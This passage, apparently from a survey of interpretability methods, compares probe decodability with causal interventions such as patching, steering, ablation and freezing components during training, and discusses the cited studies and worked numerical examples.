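Without the penalty, the probe gives the noise direction more than four times the weight of the real one. This hardly affects its predictions, because the noise coordinate is so small that it typically adds only 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011, compared with 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from the real coordinate. But it greatly weakens interventions that use the probe's direction. If an experimenter replaces an activation's component along that direction with the component from another input, the real coordinate moves only about 5% of the way to its value for the other input, because 0.25² / (0.25² + 1.1²) ≈ 0.05. With the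 penalty, it moves almost the whole way.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One is a small transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each of the three hidden states, and the probe's task is to read these probabilities. The other is Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth year of people born in the twentieth century. They measured an intervention loss, the average squared difference between the output after an intervention and the output that the changed information implies.

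For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it has the intended effect on the output, and does not take decodability into account.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
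| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the most accurate probe was the least useful for intervening, and it was almost at right angles to the DAS direction. In Llama, intervening with it gave a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The researchers tested whether the least-squares probe spreads its weight over many directions that matter only in combination. They ran DAS within the 100 directions of Llama's activations that had the most weight and found nothing that moved the output.

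Testing the probe on new data only sometimes catches the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, a clear sign of overfitting. But in the small transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, and interventions with it had no effect. Sampling noise can't fully explain this, because the main dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 92% of the probe's squared weight. This variance may be little more than rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues leave its source open.

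The researchers tried about a dozen ridge penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, so the choice relied on causal data. Decoding accuracy alone would not have led them to the same probe, because probe loss only rose as the penalty increased, while intervention loss fell and then rose again. Even the best ridge probe only halved the intervention loss in Llama. The derivation covers regression, not the logistic classifiers that most probing studies use. Still, it proves that an unregularised regression probe can put most of its weight on directions unrelated to the target, so we can't assume that the probe's direction is the one the network uses.

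### Alignment and activity

A probe's weights do not measure how much the activations vary along a direction. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found something similar in four image classifiers. For each image class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more strongly a unit responds to that class than to others) and average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

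Probes did best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Ablation did the most damage in groups that were both selective for the class and highly active. Removing the selective, highly active group from one layer of the AlexNet classifier lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, the drop was at most 60 places in any layer. The pattern was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups also mattered. Part of the pattern is to be expected, because setting a highly active unit to zero is a larger change than doing the same to a less active one.

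Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, accounted for the size of the change. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and probed it for whether each statement was true. They then broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, or features, from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature.

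The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100. This overlap of about 12% is small but well above chance, which would give 0.02 and 0.6 shared features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing equally large sets changed 6% of answers when the features ranked highly only on the probe's list, and 1% when they were random. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from garbled output. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading almost five times as far as removing the shared ones.

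The shared features had an advantage, since the researchers picked them partly for their apparent effect on the output. When they ranked features and measured effects on separate halves of the data, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 9%. Sensitivity alone was also a poor guide, as the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5% of answers. The best set of 16, chosen by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and how active it was, changed 18% of answers, although the selection used no information about the model's output. The 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6%, even though removing them took away 14% of the activation vector's length, compared with 6% for the shared set. A probe can therefore help find the features that affect the output, but its weights alone are not enough to identify them.

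Tiwari and colleagues also point out that, in a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", as one would expect after removing a signal for truth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. After the removal, 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. All these results come from one layer of one model.

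### Information that matters but is hard to decode

A network can also use information that a probe doesn't find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It also has a *class token*, which gathers information from the whole image and normally provides the answer.

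The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one input's run into another's. They took an image with shapes A and B and a copy with B deleted, so the correct counts were two and one. In the middle layers, they copied only the token at shape A from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. The network then answered two, even though shape A is in both images. The reverse swap changed its answer from two to one. Yet probes on such tokens in the middle layers recovered the count poorly.

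The pattern reversed in the last layers, where probes on shape tokens recovered the count more than 90% of the time but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes also read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Shape tokens after the last layer are decodable but inert because they have no route to a classifier that reads only the class token. The class token in the middle layers has a route, but it may be inert because later layers overwrite its contents with new information from the image. A blog post, *Lab Note*, supports this explanation with tests on five pretrained vision transformers. Its author shuffled the class tokens among 128 images at one layer at a time, so the remaining layers processed nearly every image with another image's class token. Accuracy fell substantially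 only when the shuffle was in the last layers, though probes could read increasing amounts of information about the image's label well before then.

The opposite finding, that some tokens matter but are hard to decode, is less certain. Huang and Chang trained probes with 768 inputs on only 750 images, so some of the low scores may reflect too little data, although the same number was enough in the last layers. Patching also copies everything in a token, so its effect may come from something other than an exact count. In one test, they deleted two of three shapes and then patched the remaining one from the original image. The answer rose from one to two, but never to three. These tokens seem to carry a partial signal that there are more shapes elsewhere, and a probe would have trouble decoding an exact count from that.

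*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. Adding certain vectors to a model's activations made it perform a task, even though applying the model's output matrix to those activations did not reveal the answer. A small nonlinear probe did recover the answer in five of the ten cases tested, so "not decodable" sometimes meant only that the answer could not be decoded with the output matrix.

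### Probe directions that steer

Probe directions often seem to affect a model's output. Researchers *steer* models by adding a direction to the activations as the model runs, and many take that direction from a probe. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing their probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so the direction had an effect, even if most of the features closest to it had little.

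This shows that decodability and use often go together, but not that the best direction for reading a property is also the best one for changing it. Suppose that a signal s and some unrelated noise e appear in two activations:

h₁ = s + e and h₂ = e

The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly s, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing s raises only h₁, so the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the activations also lowers h₂, which does not depend on s, and this may disturb anything that depends on h₂.

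Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models with between 8 and 12 billion weights. They used a family of directions

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference between class averages)

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. In the example above, if e has a variance of 1, this gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It starts near the probe's direction when λ is small and approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all the directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

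For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that read the concept best had a smaller λ than the one that steered best, and this ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best truthfulness probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference between class averages, while the best sentiment probe steered about as strongly (99 to 111%).

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested steering in models faced with conflicting instructions. Averaging the directions of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, gave a steering score above 0.65 in six of eight conditions, while the direction that best separated the two classes reached only 0.156. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of clinical triage in which a probe distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, but four kinds of intervention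 failed to turn that information into better decisions.

Even successful steering is limited evidence of use, because it shows that the model can respond to a direction, not that it relies on that direction for ordinary inputs. A strong enough push in almost any direction will also change the output. In the study of conflicting instructions, 98% of the model's outputs were repetition loops when it was steered along one probe direction, even though the score of 0.276 suggested some success. Steering experiments therefore need a random direction as a control, and they should measure the damage to unrelated behaviour.

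### Did the removal work?

Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may leave some of the target information in place, so that we underestimate how much the network uses that information, or it may remove other information as well, so that we overestimate it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both errors in BERT. The model had to choose the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb agrees with "boy" and not "keys". They altered BERT's information about whether the subject was singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed this target property. *Selectivity*, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, measures how little the intervention changed another property,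 the grammatical number of the distracting noun. Both range from 0 to 1.

In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations toward the opposite value instead of erasing the property. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy on the verbs fell from 98.6% to almost zero. BERT nearly always chose the form that agreed with the altered grammatical number, as we would expect if it uses that number.

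INLP's low completeness may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. They counted a removal as complete if the checking probe gave singular and plural equal probabilities. But every English subject is singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on activations like the ones that removal produces, and it might still make confident predictions about them. This is a good reason to replace information with its opposite where possible. Replacement also has limits. No method was reliable in every layer, and nonlinear edits did better than linear ones in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

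Information erased from one layer can reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove 12-tag part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probe accuracy in the later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words.

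### Side effects of ablation

A serious problem with INLP is the number of directions it removes. In the original experiment, erasing grammatical dependencies removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with more precise methods. One of them, LEACE, removes all linear information about a property by erasing only one direction per class. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal. The intact model's accuracy is 94.1%.

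| Property | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In this repetition, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE did more damage than its random control for all three. The LEACE results therefore support the original study's qualitative conclusion for these properties, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency information with LEACE lowers performance by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 87 in the original experiment. Mean projection, a simpler method based on class averages, gives a drop of about 15 points. The estimate therefore still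 depends on the method, and even a precise method may remove other information correlated with the property.

### Effects that come from the intervention

An intervention can also produce an effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. In a simple version, the first unit copies the input x but has an output weight of zero. The second is zero on every real input but has an output weight of 2. The third copies x and has an output weight of 1, so it alone produces the network's output on real inputs.

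In a run with x = 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching in the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = −1 lowers the first two units by 1 each. This gives (0, −1, 1) and an output of 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as the output for x = −1. The patch changes the output by activating a dormant pathway through the second unit, which never varies without patching. The direction therefore appears to be where the network stores x, even though its first unit has no effect on the output.

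Methods that search for a direction with a large effect are especially prone to this kind of error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared DAS with patching the whole activation vector, which involves no training. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy and applied it just before the output, the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. A direction can have a larger effect than the vector that contains it because it can leave out the part of the vector that partly counteracts the effect, and cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger effects. When the researchers changed only the objective, to a squared error that targeted the whole-vector effect, the median effect was within about 3% of that target.

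The gap can be much larger inside a network. At one verb in a film review, patching the whole vector in a small Qwen model had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching only the direction learned by DAS had 86%. Much of the extra effect came from changes in attention that patching the whole vector did not cause. This matters for *Pretty Linear Liars*, which uses DAS as its standard of comparison. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS with a squared error toward a target output, so training did not reward directions that overshot the target.

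### Backup pathways

Even a complete and precise removal can fail to show that the network uses a piece of information if the network also carries it elsewhere. Suppose that both hidden units in the two-input network carry x₁ and each has an output weight of 0.5. Setting one unit to zero halves the output but leaves its sign correct on every input. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would find no effect, although both units contribute to every answer. Larger networks also have this kind of redundancy, for instance among induction heads.

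Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after erasure doesn't show that a network ignores the information. This objection applies less to the phrase-boundary result in BERT than to most others, because Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the word-prediction layer, with no layer in between to restore it. When they removed information from earlier layers, later ones could make up for the loss. Experimenters can reduce the risk of overlooking information the network uses by removing the property from several layers and positions at once, and by measuring changes in the output probabilities as well as accuracy.

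## What does freezing a component during training reveal?

Ablation and patching start from a finished network, so they can't show whether training had to shape a component in the first place. Freezing tests exactly this. For a component C and a set of values c₀, define

freezing effect = lowest loss with C held at c₀ − lowest loss with everything trained

where "lowest" means the best that any setting of the trainable weights can do. Wimmer and colleagues describe freezing as training in a smaller space. If a network has D weights and only d of them can move, training searches a d-dimensional slice of the D-dimensional space. The slice lies inside the full space, so its lowest point can't be lower than that of the full space, and the freezing effect can't be negative.

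The effect of freezing C shows whether the network needs C's learned values, but the network may still need C when the effect is zero. In the two-input network, freezing the two hidden units at their initial values A₀ had an effect of zero, so training them was unnecessary. The network still needs the hidden layer, because holding the same weights at zero, which amounts to pruning the layer, gives an error of 1 whatever the output weights are.

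Researchers compare the losses that two training runs reach, usually on held-out data, rather than the lowest losses possible. The result therefore also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the random starting weights. The measured effect can even be negative, which means that ordinary training either missed a better solution or found one that fits the training data but generalises badly.

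### Random values and pretrained values

Freezing a component tests whether it needs to learn at all only if it is frozen at random values. If it is frozen at pretrained values, the network may still perform well because the component has already learned what it needs.

*What Should We Freeze?* taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, such as the founder or founding year of a made-up entity. The model recalled 98.8% of them when every weight was trainable and 99.0% when all attention weights were frozen at their pretrained values. Attention therefore did not have to change for the model to learn new facts. The result doesn't show whether attention had to be trained at all, because the frozen weights had already been pretrained.

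The same experiment shows that freezing weights doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same. Before the new training, the model scored 0.577 on the worst of three general multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. The score fell to 0.263 with everything trained and to 0.356 with attention frozen. Most of the damage occurred even with the attention weights unchanged. Training changed the MLPs, which also changed the vectors that attention received.

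*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) froze single layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained only on text, at either pretrained or random values. It then added small trainable parts around the frozen layer and trained them on a simulated robot task with two cubes. With layer 26 frozen at its pretrained values, the system succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with about 1% at random values. The three pretrained runs varied widely, though, scoring 96%, 88% and zero. Pretrained layer 24 was more consistent, averaging 42% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The random version of the layer had an unusual attention scaling that might have severely impaired its performance, but a random layer with the standard scaling scored zero in its single run.

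So a layer can pass one freezing test and fail the other on the same task. The difference between the two results estimates what the layer learned in pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi's comparison of pretrained and random layers works the same way.

### Random attention weights in a language model

Dong and colleagues ran the most systematic test of freezing components at random values, using Frozen-QK (random query and key weights), Frozen-MLP (random MLPs) and MixiT (a fixed random attention pattern). They searched over learning rates, batch sizes and model shapes for each task, which matters because settings that suit the standard transformer may not suit a partly frozen one.

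On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, the standard transformer reached a log perplexity (average loss per token) of 3.05, and Frozen-QK, with the same architecture and settings, reached 3.15. Freezing therefore raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from about 21 to about 23. Frozen-QK processed 24% more training examples per second because it had fewer gradients to compute. MixiT was faster still but had noticeably worse perplexity.

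Like a standard two-layer transformer, Frozen-QK can form an induction head to copy from context, but MixiT can't form induction heads. In the retrieval task, a token such as number 83 appears early in a sequence, followed by number 256. When 83 appears again at the end, the model has to output 256. In Frozen-QK's first layer, each token attends to the one before it, so the position of 256 also holds information about 83. In the second layer, the final 83 attends to that position and copies 256. Frozen-QK also did well on k-hop induction, a harder version in which the model has to chain up to 16 such lookups.

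Frozen-MLP had its largest losses when the task was to memorise arbitrary associations.

### How fixed weights produce a learned pattern

It may seem odd that random query and key weights can support something as specific as an induction head. But training can still change the vectors that these weights compare. Leaving out a scaling constant and normalisation, the attention score between the current position and an earlier one is

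score = u·(Mv)

where u is the vector at the current position, v is the vector at the earlier one, and M is the product of the query and key weights. In Frozen-QK, M never changes. Let it be the random matrix from the two-input network:

M = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

Suppose u = (1, 0) and, before training, v = (−0.8, 0.6). Then Mv = (0, 1) and the score is 0. If the only other position also has a score of 0, each gets half of the attention. Now suppose training changes the value weights in the layer below so that v = (3, 4). Then Mv = (5, 0), the score is 5, and the position's share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. The head has learned to attend to this position, although its query and key weights have not changed.

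In MixiT, the experimenter draws the share at random before training, so changing u or v can't affect it. This prevents induction, because the position to copy from depends on the tokens. After A B C A B, the model should copy from the third position, where C followed the earlier B. After C A B D B, it should copy from the fourth. A fixed pattern gives both sequences the same blend of positions, and the MLP has to compute the answer from that blend.

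Dong and colleagues also proved that one layer of attention and one MLP can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy, even with random, frozen query and key weights. (In a causal function, each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens.) The proof treats each head as a random feature and allows as many heads as necessary, much as the two-input network needed two random hidden units. The proof doesn't show that training will find the approximation or that a model with four heads can represent it, so the experiments are better evidence on both points.

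### Tasks that don't need attention to adapt

MixiT added decimal numbers with 100% accuracy, was nearly perfect on some other algorithmic tasks, and was good at judging whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative. These results are evidence that the tasks don't require attention that responds to the input. Adding two numbers of a fixed format means combining digits at known positions, which a fixed attention pattern can do. For reviews, Dong and colleagues suggest that the words taken together are mostly enough to determine the sentiment. They propose using MixiT to test whether a task needs reasoning over its context.

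The test is more reliable when MixiT succeeds than when it fails, because with too few attention heads MixiT can fail at tasks that a fixed pattern can handle. Adding heads raised its accuracy on addition and on checking balanced brackets, since each head has a different random pattern and the MLPs have more blends to use. It made no difference for the reviews.

MixiT's attention pattern is both random and the same for every input. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) separated these two properties in language models with about 500 million weights, trained on up to 15 billion tokens. In one version, the queries and keys come from a set of random vectors instead of the text, so every text gets the same pattern, though training can still improve it. Another version computes queries and keys from the raw token embeddings, so the pattern depends on the text but can't use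 the output of earlier layers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

| Source of queries and keys | Where applied | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current activations (standard) | Every layer | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed random vectors | Every layer | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| One fixed text | Every layer | 79.1 | 1.4% |
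| Raw token embeddings | Every layer | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| Fixed random vectors | Alternate layers | 39.3 | 22.0% |

A learned pattern is therefore not enough if it can't vary with the input. More surprisingly, the version based on raw embeddings did little better than the fixed patterns. Induction heads would explain this. To copy the token that followed an earlier B, a head has to find a position where the previous token was B. An earlier layer adds that information to the residual stream, and the raw embedding doesn't contain it. Frozen-QK can use this information because it still computes attention from the current activations, even though its query and key weights are random.

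In the last row, where every second layer had standard attention, nearly all of the loss disappeared. Xue and colleagues' results thus support the claim that a language model needs some attention that adapts to the input, but not the claim that every layer needs it.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, took this further by choosing which heads to fix. They trained a model of 124 million weights normally for half of its training, found the heads whose attention patterns varied least from text to text, and replaced each one's pattern with its average. The value and output weights continued to train. Fixing 36 of the 144 heads this way raised perplexity by 0.77%. In a model with a billion weights, fixing a quarter of the heads raised it by 0.51%. Choosing the same number of heads at random from each layer nearly doubled the increase in the smaller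 model.

The heads they fixed were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely. These heads gave 19% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers. Li and colleagues also kept training the fixed patterns, still using the same pattern for every input, and this lowered perplexity by only 0.01%. Training had therefore essentially finished improving those patterns by the halfway point. The result doesn't show that they could have been fixed from the start, because they were averages taken from trained heads.

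### Depth and collapsing representations

A more drastic kind of freezing, known as the random transformer, leaves every attention and MLP weight at its random value and trains only the embeddings and the output matrix. Dong and colleagues compared it with MixiT on decimal addition:

| Layers | MixiT | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 100% | 22.9% |

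A two-layer model can learn the task with everything between the embeddings and the output matrix frozen, but an eight-layer model fails. This seems to show that something in between has to be trained in the deeper model, even though the task is the same and extra layers shouldn't make it harder. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to *rank collapse*, in which the vectors at different positions become more and more alike as they pass through the layers.

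Two positions are enough to see how this happens. Write their vectors as m + d and m − d, where m is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. Randomly initialised attention is close to uniform, so each position receives about the average of the two, which is m. If the value weights simply copy, adding this to the residual stream gives 2m + d and 2m − d. After eight layers, the vectors are 256m + d and 256m − d. The difference is still there, but it is tiny relative to the shared part, and the output matrix has to read the answer from it. (Real value weights and normalisation change the rate of growth.)

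MixiT's random matrix avoids this by design. Each position keeps its own vector and adds a random mixture of all the vectors, with mixing weights that sum to zero. With weights of w and −w, the first position becomes

m + d + w(m + d) − w(m − d) = m + (1 + 2w)d

The shared part cancels out of the mixture, so it doesn't grow.

To check the explanation, Dong and colleagues measured the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens on Wikipedia text. In the random transformer, it rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32, though it dipped slightly between 8 and 16. In MixiT, it never exceeded 0.003. These results fit the explanation but don't isolate the cause of the failure on addition, because the two models differ both in how they mix positions and in their MLPs, which are trained only in MixiT. Testing a version of MixiT with frozen MLPs would separate the two factors.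 Whichever factor is responsible, a large freezing effect in a deep network may mean only that random layers pass signals on badly.

### A zero effect from a poor baseline

A freezing effect near zero can also mislead, because it is the difference between two results and both may be bad. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) found this in small transformers on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for handling long sequences. In the CIFAR10 task, the model sorts photographs into ten classes, reading each as a string of 1,024 grey pixels. In PathFinder, another image task, it decides whether a path connects two points. In ListOps it evaluates nested lists of operations, in Retrieval (unrelated to Dong and colleagues' task) it compares two documents, and in Text it classifies the sentiment of film reviews, reading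 one character at a time.

They froze all the attention weights, including the value and output weights, at random values and trained the rest from labels. In a second version, they also froze the MLPs. The last column of the table gives accuracy after *masked pretraining*, in which the network first learns to fill in hidden parts of the same task's inputs without labels, and then trains on the labels with nothing frozen.

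| Task | Everything trained | Attention frozen | Attention and MLPs frozen | Masked pretraining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.468 | 0.72 |
| PathFinder | 0.672 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| ListOps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Retrieval | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Text | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The freezing results for CIFAR10 and PathFinder are averages over five runs with standard deviations of at most 0.008, while those for the other tasks come from single runs. The paper gives the drop on Retrieval with both parts frozen as 0.09, but 0.78 − 0.67 is 0.11. Rounding can't explain the difference, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong.

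In the first two columns, freezing attention made little difference except on PathFinder, where it reduced the network to guessing. On CIFAR10, it even improved accuracy. These results don't show that attention is unimportant for the other tasks, because the last column shows that the same architecture can reach much higher accuracy on all five. Training from labels had therefore left most of the network's potential unused. On Text, the network scored 0.65 whether or not its middle layers were trained, which suggests that it had learned little from labels alone beyond what the embeddings and the final classifier could do.

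Training from labels changed attention a good deal in the ordinary runs, but not in a way that helped on new images. In the first layer of the CIFAR10 network, the query weights started with a norm (overall size) of 4.7 and moved a distance of 7.9 during training from labels, compared with 24.5 during masked pretraining.

Coser and colleagues see this mainly as an optimisation problem, in which training from labels fails to find a good solution. Their training accuracies support that view only in part. With one layer on CIFAR10, pretraining raised training accuracy from 0.69 to 0.93 and held-out accuracy from 0.48 to 0.60, so the ordinary run had failed to fit the training data. With three layers, the ordinary run fitted 88% of the training images but classified only half of the held-out images correctly. Pretraining raised training accuracy by 8 points and held-out accuracy by 22. Much of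 the deeper network's problem was therefore poor generalisation, and freezing attention may have helped by leaving fewer weights to overfit with.

### Transplanting pretrained weights

Coser and colleagues tested which pretrained weights accounted for the benefit of pretraining by copying some of them into a fresh network, leaving the other weights random, and then training the whole network on labeled data.

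| Weights copied from the pretrained network | CIFAR10 | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.672 |
| Attention | 0.532 | 0.686 |
| Attention and normalisation | 0.515 | 0.677 |
| Attention and embeddings | 0.578 | 0.709 |
| Attention, normalisation and embeddings | 0.714 | 0.781 |
| MLPs, normalisation and embeddings | 0.495 | 0.669 |
| All | 0.721 | 0.850 |

Attention, together with its normalisation and embeddings, accounts for 97% of the gain on CIFAR10 and 61% on PathFinder. The normalisation and embeddings did nothing when copied with the MLPs instead, so attention is essential to the gain. But it isn't sufficient, because copying attention alone brought CIFAR10 to 0.532, about the same as freezing it at random values. Coser and colleagues explain that a head's pattern depends on the vectors it receives as well as on its weights, so pretrained query and key weights may produce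 the wrong pattern when they receive random embeddings. The same dependence on inputs let Frozen-QK form useful patterns even though its query and key weights were random.

Single-layer networks have no earlier layers to cause such a mismatch. In these networks, copying only the query and key weights produced the full gain (0.607 on CIFAR10, against 0.603 for copying everything), while copying everything except those weights gave 0.502. The PathFinder results followed the same pattern, though the full gain was only 3 points.

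Other work has found that the benefit of pretraining can come from one component. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pretrained transformers on abstract sequences generated by simple rules, then copied only the attention weights, only the MLP weights, or all the weights. Copying one component often gave better results than copying the whole model.

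Pretrained weights may help for more reasons than their size. Size is a plausible explanation because, on CIFAR10, the norm of the first layer's query weights grew from 4.7 to 25.5 during pretraining, and larger query and key weights make attention more sharply focused. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested this kind of explanation on other tasks, with different models that were pretrained on abstract data. Rewarding sharper attention during training did not reproduce the benefit, and neither rescaling nor general sharpening could account for it. Adding even modest random noise to the pretrained weights quickly lowered accuracy, so their exact values seem to matter.

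### Why labels may not teach attention

In the single-layer networks, masked pretraining mainly made attention favour nearby positions. Coser and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why training on labels might not produce this preference. Their networks average the final vectors over all positions before classifying, which can hide the effect of attention.

If four tokens have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, uniform attention gives every position the overall average, so every output is 0. If each position instead attends only to the other token in its pair (the first two or the last two), the outputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The outputs average 0 in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the average can't distinguish the two patterns, and training on the labels favours neither. Masked pretraining compares each output with the token at that position. The average squared error is 1 under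 uniform attention and 0 under the neighbour pattern, so masked pretraining favours attending to neighbours from the start.

In general, when attention starts out uniform, the gradient of the label loss is exactly zero for any change in the attention scores that leaves the total attention received by each position the same. The gradient of the reconstruction loss is generally not zero if the change favours tokens that resemble each other. The proof assumes that the attention outputs are averaged directly. The real networks have MLPs between attention and the average, and an MLP that squared each output would give averages of 0 and 1 in the example. Labels can therefore provide a signal about the pattern in principle, and the theory explains at most why that signal is weak.

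If attention fails to learn a preference for neighbours from labels, building that preference in should help. Coser and colleagues tried several schemes that change how attention scores depend on distance. Without pretraining, the best raised CIFAR10 accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60, a little under half of the gain from masked pretraining. On PathFinder, none got above 0.68 without pretraining. Tracing a path across an image requires links between distant pixels, so a preference for neighbours can be only part of what attention has to learn for this task.

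## When does freezing give the wrong answer about a component?

A freezing experiment compares two networks that learned under different conditions, so it can give the wrong answer about a component in two ways. The component may do a lot in the ordinary network even if the frozen network performs just as well. If the frozen network performs worse, the component may still not need to learn. These errors have different causes and need different controls.

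### Other components can take over

Suppose two components, a and b, contribute to one output, (a + b)x, and the target is x, which is +1 or −1. The error is (1 − a − b)², and its gradient is −2(1 − a − b) for both a and b. Both start at zero, but a learns nine times as fast, so training ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Removing a from the trained network raises the error from 0 to 0.81. But if we freeze a at zero from the start, b grows to 1 and the error is again 0. The freezing effect is zero, although a supplies 90% of the output in the ordinary network.

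In ordinary training, b learns little because a learns faster and removes most of the error that b would have learned from. By the time b reaches 0.09, a is already at 0.81 and the gradient's size is only 0.2. When a is frozen at zero, the gradient at the same value of b is 1.82, about nine times as large.

In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of compensation in networks that combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress the text read so far into a fixed-size state. Their test networks had two layers of each kind and had to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. The researchers measured a layer's contribution by replacing its output with the output from a run with a different digit and recording how much the network's preference for the correct digit fell.

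In ordinary training, the recurrent layers did most of the copying. When the researchers froze those layers partway through, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply, and their gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in the ordinary run. After the recurrent layers were unfrozen, the attention layers contributed even more if the freeze had begun before step 125, but the recurrent layers recovered some of their contribution if it had begun later. The copying ability can therefore develop in either kind of layer of the same network, and freezing influences which.

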